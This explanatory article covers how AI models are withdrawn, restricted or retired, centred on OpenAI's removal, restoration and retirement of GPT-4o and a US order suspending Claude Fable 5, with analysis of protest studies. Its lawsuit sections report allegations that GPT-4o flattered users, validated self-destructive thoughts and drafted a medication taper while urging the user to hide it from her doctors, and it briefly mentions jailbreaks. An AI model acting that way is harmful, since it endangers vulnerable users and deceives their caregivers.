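# Mandated retirement or restriction of widely used AI models

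## What it means to withdraw an AI model

Developers of artificial intelligence regularly end access to models that people still use. A model is a trained program that answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation. ChatGPT, the chat service of the American company OpenAI, has run on a succession of them. Withdrawal covers any act that ends or restricts users' access to a model, permanently or temporarily. Most withdrawals are routine replacements of an old model with a newer one, but a few become public disputes. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer.

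### How a model reaches its users

Most people use AI models through a chat app. The app sends each message to computers that the model's developer owns or rents, where the model runs, and the answer comes back. Other companies' software uses the same computers through a programming interface (API). A shop's customer-service tool, for instance, sends the customer's question along with the name of the model that should answer it. Cloud companies also resell access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through its own service, Bedrock, and through a version of Anthropic's platform. A model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers is a hosted model, and the customer never holds a copy.

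The developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model without the user's cooperation. The developer stops answering requests that name the model and asks its resellers to do the same. This can happen within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Reuters reported the same day, in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, that AWS had confirmed the request, which covered all users in all regions.

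When a withdrawal isn't urgent, the routes to a model often close at different times. Under its *Model lifecycle* rules, AWS sets its own end dates for the models it resells. These may differ from the developer's, and a customer with a private arrangement may keep access after them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and the matching API version four days later, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, while an older version, dated November 2024, stayed on OpenAI's list. A report that a company "has withdrawn" a model is therefore of little use unless it specifies which route closed and when.

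People using a chat app notice at once when a model is withdrawn, but in software built on the model, the loss can surface late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and estimated that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Human reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to something in service and 45% as planned changes. Some programs failed without anyone noticing, including a breed-identification tool that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Longer notice was associated with fewer late moves. The late share was 89% for Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days and 13% for a one-year notice from OpenAI. However, the OpenAI retirement required developers to rewrite code rather than change a model name, which may itself have made them plan ahead.

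None of these mechanisms exist for an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. After publishing the weights, a developer can take down its download page and cloud companies can stop offering the model, but they cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines. A government can still forbid the use of those copies, but it has to find the users to enforce the ban. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for pulling back models after release, leaves out open models for this reason and calls the restrictions it proposes "largely unenforceable" for such models. The paper also sketches a scenario in which a company's weights leak. A leak puts a hosted model in much the same position as a published one.

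The weights of a hosted model, by contrast, usually still exist after the model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying the weights as an option, but Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, as Kim notes. The developer can restart the service if it is willing to pay for the machines, so users who want a model back can ask for that.

### From a stricter filter to retirement

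O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, limiting what it can do, limiting what people may use it for, and shutting it down completely. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats them as a continuum. The cases that have caused disputes can be roughly ordered by how much of the product becomes unavailable.

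At the mild end, the developer keeps the model running but tightens its safeguards, for example with a filter that stops answers containing malicious code, so users see more refusals. A stronger measure is rerouting, in which the system sends a user's message to a different model from the one the user selected. Anthropic built rerouting into Fable 5 from the start. AWS told customers that Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, and that they would pay the Opus 4.8 price for those answers. OpenAI began rerouting some sensitive or emotional conversations in September 2025, sometimes in the middle of a chat.

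A developer can also remove a single function, as the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, did in 2023 when it took out erotic role-play. It can also deny a group of people or a whole country all access to a model while everyone else keeps full use of it. The US directive on Fable 5 was of this type on paper, since it barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. All these measures are restrictions, which limit who may use a model, where, or for what, but otherwise leave it available.

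Suspension temporarily withdraws the model from everyone, and the model can return once some condition is met. Fable 5's withdrawal turned out to be a suspension, because the government lifted its controls on 30 June and service resumed on 1 July, as the Japanese IT company Classmethod recorded in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Retirement is permanent. The developer usually announces it in advance, and it tends to happen in stages. On Bedrock, a model moves from "Active" to "Legacy" and then to "End-of-Life", when requests fail. Legacy is a notice period of six months or 45 days in which new customers cannot adopt the model and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without use.

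This order is a weak guide to how much any one person loses. Someone who chose GPT-4o for emotional conversations loses most of what a retirement would take if those conversations now go to another model. Breadth still matters, because a full shutdown also affects people who had no part in the problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that a full shutdown conflicts with the stability that dependent services and researchers repeating experiments rely on.

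How much disruption a withdrawal causes also depends on its timing. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to act once a model was built into many other products, and the later cases involve such models.

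### Who decides, and for what reason

Developers often decide on their own to withdraw a model. Without a request from any regulator, OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it will end API access to six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on 23 October 2026.

In other cases the developer decides under pressure. After a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry or bad publicity, a company expects worse if it does nothing, so it changes the product before anyone compels it to. Outsiders can seldom tell how much the pressure influenced the decision. Pressure can also lead a developer to restore access to a model, as it did with GPT-4o. Reversal pressure is the combined protest, cancellations, lobbying, lawsuits and lost revenue that push a decision-maker to restore access.

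Finally, a government may issue an order, under legal powers that vary widely between countries. The company may still have to decide how to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered foreign nationals, and that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality. Anthropic said this was the only way to comply immediately. It is fair to say that the government took Fable 5 offline, but that description combines the government's decision to restrict foreign nationals' access with Anthropic's decision to disable the models for everyone.

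A model may be suspended or retired for different reasons. A recall is a suspension or retirement of a released model because someone has judged it unsafe. More often, a model is withdrawn because it is old. It occupies machines that newer models could use, and few people may still be using it. AWS tells its customers that in most cases developers end a model after newer versions become available. Models can also be withdrawn for political reasons.

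Decision-makers often have several reasons for withdrawing a model, and the reason they give may not be the one that drove the decision. OpenAI presented its August 2025 change as progress to a better model, and listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements. With Fable 5, the government cited national security, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. The Indian Express, in *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*, placed the order in the context of an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic reportedly refused to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. That dispute does not prove what motivated the order, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to call the danger small.

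A claim of urgent danger is harder to believe when the withdrawal comes with months of notice, when the same model stays on sale by another route, or when rival models with the same abilities are left alone. But these signs can mislead. A model may be bad for lonely people who talk to it every night and harmless inside an accounting tool, in which case it is consistent to close the chat app and keep the API open.

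### When a newer model does not replace the old one

When developers retire a model, they usually offer a successor, which usually performs better on their own tests. But it is an equivalent replacement only if it serves the purposes for which people used the old model.

Suppose a user has spent a year doing creative work with one model, knows its quirks, has prompts that suit it, and likes the way it talks. Its successor scores higher on mathematics and coding, but this user finds it a worse replacement because it is curt and the old prompts no longer produce the same kind of text. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected posts with similar complaints from the protest against GPT-4o's first removal. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. Another had given the chatbot a name and a personality, and said that without GPT-4o it was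 no longer the same companion.

Wu used a language model to classify a larger set of posts from the same movement, written under a protest hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 28% of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users argued that no alternative could replace it, and in 37% they appealed to trust or to the continuity of a relationship. The posts are good evidence of what the protesters objected to, but they cannot show how many ChatGPT users found the successor adequate.

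Moving software to a new model also takes much more work for some customers than for others. In Kim's data, a program that only sends prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines of code to switch. A program built on a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own examples, needed nearly 700 because the extra training does not carry over. The same successor can therefore require a trivial change for one customer and a rebuild for another, and neither can predict which from an average test score.

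### What users do next

A user who loses a model can switch to another lawfully available product (substitution), keep using the model by a route the decision-maker meant to close (evasion), protest, or give up. Evasion includes giving a false birth date after a ban on minors, connecting through another country after a national block, and using a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Using GPT-4o through an API that OpenAI had left open was not evasion, because nobody meant to close that route.

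The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard way of thinking about such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a product or an organisation gets worse, people can leave it (exit) or stay and complain in the hope of improving it (voice), and loyalty affects which they choose. Voice becomes more likely when leaving is difficult or expensive. When a model is withdrawn, the product is gone before the customer can decide to leave it, so exit has to mean leaving the company. Much substitution is then not exit, because a ChatGPT user who moves from GPT-4o to its successor remains a customer. Evasion also fits Hirschman's scheme poorly, because the user neither leaves nor complains.

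Exit is rare among software developers. Kim found that only 8% of the code changes that named a new model switched to a different company's model, and the share was no higher when the change reported a breakage. Another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. Lai argues that people attached to a chatbot felt unable to exit because ChatGPT had become central to their work or study, and because they thought of the companion as bound to GPT-4o itself, so that no competitor could house it. That left them with voice. Wu's figures are consistent with this, since alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify. But this is weak evidence, because people who had quietly moved to a competitor had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

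Psychological reactance might explain why some people fight hard over a change that affects them little, which Hirschman's scheme does not. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people feel an urge to recover a freedom they believe they have when someone takes it away, and that the urge is stronger when the restriction is open and comes from outside. On this view, protest and evasion have a common source, and how a model is withdrawn matters apart from what users lose.

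Lai looked for the pattern in 1,482 posts. About half of those with strongly coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. The language of grief and friendship showed no such increase. Reactance would predict this result, but only 31 posts used the coercive wording, and the full set came from 381 accounts. A simpler explanation is that people who write "forced" are already arguing about choice, so they would be expected to mention rights as well.

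Giving up is the hardest response to study. Kim counted projects whose developers changed the code, and Lai and Wu counted people who posted. These data sets leave out developers who abandoned a broken app and users who stopped using the chatbot.

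## GPT-4o removed and restored, August 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and a year later it was still the default model for most ChatGPT users. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5, began making it the default for everyone, and retired eight older models from the app, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from its menu, and conversations begun with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Yet in its *ChatGPT release notes* for the same day, OpenAI gave 30 days' warning that it would retire an older voice feature.

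The removal mainly affected free users and subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025), customers on the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans could still use the older models, although one protester quoted by Lai complained of having no GPT-4o on a Team account. Software that used GPT-4o through the API kept working.

OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT's menu, where users had been choosing among names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many stayed on the default and never tried the newer models. With GPT-5, a component called the autoswitcher selected the model automatically. Fortune (2025) described the new system as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper than others, and reported that many users resented the loss of control. The autoswitcher broke down on launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted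 that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The first complaints therefore compared GPT-4o with a replacement that was partly broken.

Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit within hours. Some were from people whose work routines had been disrupted. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints for OpenAI to Start Bringing* quoted a subscriber who had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing, and who cancelled after two years of paying. Others had lost something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

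### How long GPT-4o was gone

Reports of how long GPT-4o took to return range from 24 hours to five days, mostly because they count different events. Shortly before noon Pacific time on Friday 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus users. He had opened a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which quickly filled with complaints. Gizmodo's figure of 24 hours is based on this promise.

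OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o in two steps. BGR reported that Plus subscribers got the model back over the weekend of 9 and 10 August. At first they had to switch on a setting for legacy models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI returned the model to every paying user's menu by default. A second Gizmodo article, *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt*, put the return 72 hours after the removal, counting to a series of posts by Altman on the Sunday. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI brings back GPT-4o after user revolt*, dated the return to the Tuesday.

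Eastgate Software's *GPT-5 launch sparks unprecedented backlash over AI model changes*, a software vendor's summary of press coverage, conflicts with this sequence by describing GPT-5 as the only model available on Monday 11 August. BGR's report is better evidence because its writer was a Plus subscriber describing the menu in their own account. The reports may differ because a subscriber who had not found the legacy setting would still have seen only GPT-5 that Monday. OpenAI most likely promised to bring GPT-4o back about one day after removing it, gave Plus users the first working access after two or three days, and fully restored it for paying customers after five days. It did not restore the model for free users.

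The gap was so short that few people needed a lasting substitute. Eastgate Software wrote that many protesters turned to Google or Anthropic, but Lai found relatively few posts about moving elsewhere. Willison thought a small, determined group might move to other companies' chat apps that used GPT-4o through the API. None of them counted the people who moved.

### What OpenAI admitted and promised

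Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quoted a post on X in which Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models that people's workflows depended on had been a mistake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not continuing to offer GPT-4o, "at least in the interim, was a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). Both men regretted the abrupt removal, but neither said that OpenAI should keep the model indefinitely.

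The promises were limited in the same way. On 12 August Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." He did not say how much, and he had already told Reddit users that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support the model. Turley promised consumers the kind of predictability that enterprise customers already had, which Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* took to mean a published retirement schedule. OpenAI was therefore free to retire GPT-4o later, and did so in February 2026. In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a user on OpenAI's forum claimed to have received a stronger, written assurance in June 2025 that GPT-4o would stay available after GPT-5 arrived. Nobody appears to have verified this claim.

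On 15 August, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", after users had found the first version too reserved. The company said it had found no increase in sycophancy (excessive flattery) in internal tests compared with the earlier GPT-5. Altman had said he wanted the new personality to be warmer than before but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o's.

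Platformer argued that developers should give at least several months' notice before they shut off a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. But notice does not prevent grief. Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut them off two months later, and about 200 people still held a mock funeral in a San Francisco warehouse. Platformer saw the event as a preview of what developers should now expect. The parallel with GPT-4o is loose, because ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users and a much more varied public. The voice feature is a closer test of the effect of notice, since it belonged to the same product and its users had 30 days' warning. The warning gave them time to lobby as well as prepare. They objected, and on 9 September OpenAI decided to keep the feature while it worked on their complaints.

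### What the protesters wrote

Lai's study is the most detailed account of the August protest. It covers the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that carried the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

About 13% of the posts (192) showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on GPT-4o as a tool. About 27% (402) showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated the model as a friend or companion, and 6.3% (93) showed both. Almost 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten themes.

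The 13% figure overstates dependence on the model for work in the ordinary sense. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity and automated tasks. In Lai's codebook, the same heading also covers posts whose writers felt that the model understood them or gave them confidence. The heading also includes one-sided emotional bonding, though the coders found that in 325 posts, more than the heading's published total of 192. The balance between work and attachment is therefore approximate, though attachment was clearly the more common theme.

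Lai also wanted to know why individual disappointment became a protest about users' rights, and suspected that the loss of choice was responsible. To test this, a program searched each post for set phrases and scored it from 0 to 3:

- 0: no wording about lost choice
- 1: an abrupt change, as in "suddenly changed" or "without warning"
- 2: an explicit statement that users could not choose, as in "no option"
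- 3: the language of force, as in "forced" or "dictated"

A post that matched several levels was counted only at the highest one. Separate word lists were used to identify two kinds of protest, one about rights, consent and users' voice, and the other about grief, friendship and betrayal.

The results are risk ratios: the share of posts with a given kind of protest in one group divided by the share in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The brackets give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

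| Wording about lost choice | Kind of protest | Posts with the wording | Other posts | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (score 1 to 3) | Rights | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) |
| Any (score 1 to 3) | Grief and attachment | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |
| Explicit or coercive (score 2 or 3) | Rights | 30.6% | 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97) |
| Explicit or coercive (score 2 or 3) | Grief and attachment | 15.3% | 13.6% | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) |

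Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were about twice as likely as other posts to make claims about rights. The differences for grief and attachment were smaller and could be due to chance, since both ranges include 1. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into claims about fair treatment.

The data support a narrower conclusion, because the doubling comes entirely from the 31 posts that scored 3. Among the 41 posts that scored 2, whose writers said outright that they could not choose, 14.6% used rights language, no more than among posts with lower scores. Coercive wording did predict rights language, but part of that link may come from the method. Lai describes the word lists as mutually exclusive, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language, so a single phrase could count as both.

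In Lai's comparison with human judgement, the program also missed about nine in ten of the posts in which readers saw any loss of choice. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account posted 79 times, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The formula behind the ranges in the table treats every post as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

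Lai presents the results as associations and acknowledges that English posts on one platform over nine days may not represent users in general. On 8 August, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o, so six of the nine days came after that promise. The sample is good evidence of how committed protesters explained their anger, but it can't establish which complaints led OpenAI to reverse its decision. The typical #keep4o post got 440 views, far fewer than the most popular Reddit complaints.

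### Japanese and English reactions

GPT-4o had devoted users in many countries, and their reactions to its removal may have differed by country. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito assigned each post to one of six categories, including emotional attachment, insults and comparisons of performance.

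Attachment was the main theme of 58 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 English ones (38%), making it about twice as common in Japanese. Naito reports the gap as an odds ratio of 5.88 (95% interval 2.86 to 12.09), which is higher because it compares odds of 58 to 16 in Japanese with 29 to 47 in English. English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of how OpenAI runs its platform.

Naito explains the gap with a theory from cultural psychology that people in East Asian cultures tend to define themselves through their relationships, while people in Western cultures tend to see themselves as independent individuals. The study did not test this explanation. Naito did not know where the writers lived or how they saw themselves, and language is only a rough guide to culture.

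The coding rules may also have widened the gap. Naito excluded jokes that showed no lasting attachment and assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category. Difficult cases more often involved sarcasm and memes in English, and uncertain emotional tone in Japanese. Both rules therefore tended to raise the Japanese figure relative to the English one. An English post that expressed grief through a meme could easily be coded as "other", a category that included almost a third of the English posts.

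Naito was the only human coder, used GPT-5 as the second coder, and settled the 27 disagreements between them. The sample was small, and Naito found it by searching for words such as "4o", which favours people who cared enough to name the model. The study makes it plausible that Japanese users wrote about the loss in more personal terms, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many users in either language felt that way.

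### Why OpenAI could reverse so quickly

OpenAI had kept running GPT-4o in the API and, according to BGR, on the more expensive ChatGPT plans. To restore it to Plus users, the company had to add it back to the model menu and find enough computing capacity for the extra conversations. Limited capacity restricted access to some other models. GPT-4.5 returned only for subscribers to Pro, which cost $200 a month, because it "costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips on which models run), Altman said.

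OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers, who could cancel if they were unhappy. Many Reddit users said they were cancelling, and Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the model's return to those cancellations. It is unclear how many people actually left, since the claims came from the protesters themselves. But Altman said OpenAI would prioritize paying ChatGPT users when allocating capacity, followed by existing API customers and then the free service. OpenAI also raised Plus subscribers' weekly limit for GPT-5's slower reasoning mode from 200 messages to 3,000.

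OpenAI had explained the removal of GPT-4o as a simplification, so it had no safety decision to retract when it restored the model. It did have safety concerns about GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that in April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable, and shortly before the GPT-5 launch it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But it had never announced that the model was too dangerous to offer. If it had, restoring GPT-4o after a day of complaints would have meant either retracting that finding or knowingly selling an unsafe product.

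This limits how much the episode can be used to predict reactions to withdrawals for safety. Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, developers and regulators will find later safety changes politically and commercially damaging. The August protest shows that such damage can occur quickly. But OpenAI gave way over a matter of convenience, and the posts Naito collected were reactions to a product launch, so they are little evidence of how the same users would have reacted to a safety order.

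OpenAI also needed nobody's permission to restore GPT-4o, because no regulator had asked for its removal and no law prevented its return. Protesters knew that Altman could bring it back, and they addressed 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's sample to his account.

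## GPT-4o retired for good, February 2026

Before OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, it had withdrawn one update that made the model too flattering and admitted that the model could miss signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison quoted OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT to help users think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" without giving an answer. OpenAI also listed lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements.

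A model that agrees too readily can confirm a delusion or go along with the reasoning of someone who is suicidal, though it does little harm when someone wants a recipe. OpenAI responded by adjusting GPT-4o and building a more careful successor. On 6 November 2025 the X account "roon", whose owner Wu identifies as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further, writing that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". (An aligned model behaves as its developers intend.) The writer later deleted the post, and it was never company policy.

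### What the lawsuits allege

Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this and blames any harm on Adam's "misuse" of the product. Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Lawyers in that case say ChatGPT worsened his mental-health crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. In November 2025 the New York Times reported four wrongful-death suits, one of which called ChatGPT "defective and inherently dangerous".

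A later case specifically concerns GPT-4o. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on about 12 February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Her parents sued in October. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their allegation that GPT-4o drew up a schedule to take her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days and urged her to keep it from her doctors. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model was no longer available, which doesn't address whether the company should have acted sooner.

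The plaintiffs want money, and some also want changes to the product. According to the Wan complaint, OpenAI could have put prescription advice off-limits, since its rulebook already bans reproducing copyrighted text and does not let users override that ban. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide, seek damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety. Both proposals would restrict ChatGPT regardless of which model it uses. Habib died in April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o had left the app, so retiring the model did not end the complaints about ChatGPT.

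The litigation was still growing in the autumn of 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits on 16 October, including Habib's. Eight US states have sued separately over harm to users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). The Wan case joined a coordinated group of product-liability claims over GPT-4o. When it was filed, OpenAI had not answered in court and no judge had ruled on the allegations. The suits describe in detail how a chatbot might contribute to a death, but they cannot show how often that happens or whether another model would have done better.

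### Rerouting from September 2025

While GPT-4o remained on sale, OpenAI's main safety measure was to send some of its conversations to other models. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a router that could pass sensitive conversations to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed that the system might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. Wu records both statements. GPT-4o stayed in the menu and continued to answer other messages.

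Routing let OpenAI keep a popular model available while a more careful one handled the conversations that worried the company. Someone who used GPT-4o to draft advertisements might never have noticed. But the measure depended on the router identifying those conversations correctly. Errors could take GPT-4o away from people who were in no danger, or leave people at risk talking to it.

Protesters complained of the first error. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) claims that the router responded to any personal language, and that 79% of people who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid found it harder or impossible to use. The percentage comes from the campaigners' own survey of 604 people. Those most annoyed by rerouting had the most reason to answer, so it is weak evidence about subscribers in general. OpenAI had announced the rerouting more than three weeks before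 the uproar, although the movement calls it silent and many users evidently learned of it only when their own chats changed.

The Wan complaint, if accurate, describes the second error. In January 2026, when the router had been running for about four months, Wan asked about reducing her medicine, and GPT-4o still wrote the schedule. A router that screens for emotional distress could easily miss a calm question about dosage.

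### Fifteen days' notice

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, as it had announced on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose.

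Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, but individual subscribers got 15 days. OpenAI had given users of its older voice feature 30 days. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as they stood later in 2026, software developers get at least six months' notice for generally available models. Notice as short as about two weeks is allowed only for previews, which OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on. According to the #keep4o movement, Altman had also said in a livestream in late October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". Those plans could change in three months, but subscribers who believed him had little reason to prepare.

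OpenAI gave two reasons for the retirement. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered what people had valued in GPT-4o, with better support for creative work, a choice of styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Neither reason was a safety finding, so this was a retirement rather than a recall. In the same notice, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer "preachy" answers and progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults.

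Safety may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI's recommended successors had stronger safeguards, and removing GPT-4o from the app moved its remaining users to those models. But OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers and, for a few weeks, to some business customers. That would be hard to defend if it had privately concluded that the model was dangerous in every setting.

### Who could still choose GPT-4o

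The 0.1% figure depends on whom OpenAI counted as a user. OpenAI had never restored GPT-4o to the free service, so most people on ChatGPT could not have selected it. The #keep4o movement objected that OpenAI had measured use by a paying minority as a share of some 800 million people. OpenAI did not specify in its notice which users it counted.

The number of people affected is equally uncertain. Fortune (2026) put it at about 100,000, based on 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users. The same share of 800 million users would be 800,000.

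If OpenAI counted everyone, the share was larger among users who could select GPT-4o. The reported 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access if one user in twenty had it, or 1% if one in ten did. The protesters are right that the published figure probably understates the model's appeal to subscribers. Even at 2%, though, the great majority of subscribers chose something else on any given day.

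The figure understates GPT-4o's popularity in two other ways. A daily count leaves out someone who opened the model once a week for a writing project. And by January the router had been intercepting emotional conversations for months, so some people who had liked GPT-4o for those conversations may have stopped selecting it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining users depended on the model, which was what the protest was about.

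### What the protesters asked for

Wu collected 61,846 public posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the rest according to a written codebook. The model first set aside posts too vague to interpret, which left 57,419. It then separately identified each post's main theme, its reasons for keeping GPT-4o and its demands.

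About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason and 48% made a demand. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons and could combine a demand for access with up to two other demands.

| | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons** (22,879 posts) | Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| | Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| | Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
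| | No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| | Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| | Personal support and a shared history of work | 11.4% |
| **Demands** (27,560 posts) | OpenAI should explain itself and answer for its decisions | 46.3% |
| | Keep or restore access | 42.1% |
| | Stop rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| | Let users choose their model | 19.8% |
| | Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
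| | Recognise the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| | Fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| | Preserve the model long-term or release its weights | 3.5% |
| | Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

Wu stresses that the movement wanted more than its old model back. Among the posts with a demand, 58% contained only demands other than access, and 19% contained only a demand for access. The 58% figure is probably too high, because every post collected had a hashtag meaning "keep 4o", which the codebook did not count as a demand. A post that read "OpenAI owes us an explanation #keep4o" would therefore have counted as a call for accountability alone. The finding that protesters also cared about explanations, choice and rerouting does not depend on this rule. It is also more useful, because a company could meet several of those demands and still retire the model.

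The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons, but not of demands, by comparing five language models with one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement between the reader and the majority of the models was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The collection also averages almost ten posts per account, so a committed minority may have shaped it, and it leaves out everyone who kept quiet or complained elsewhere.

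### Whether the newer models had less empathy

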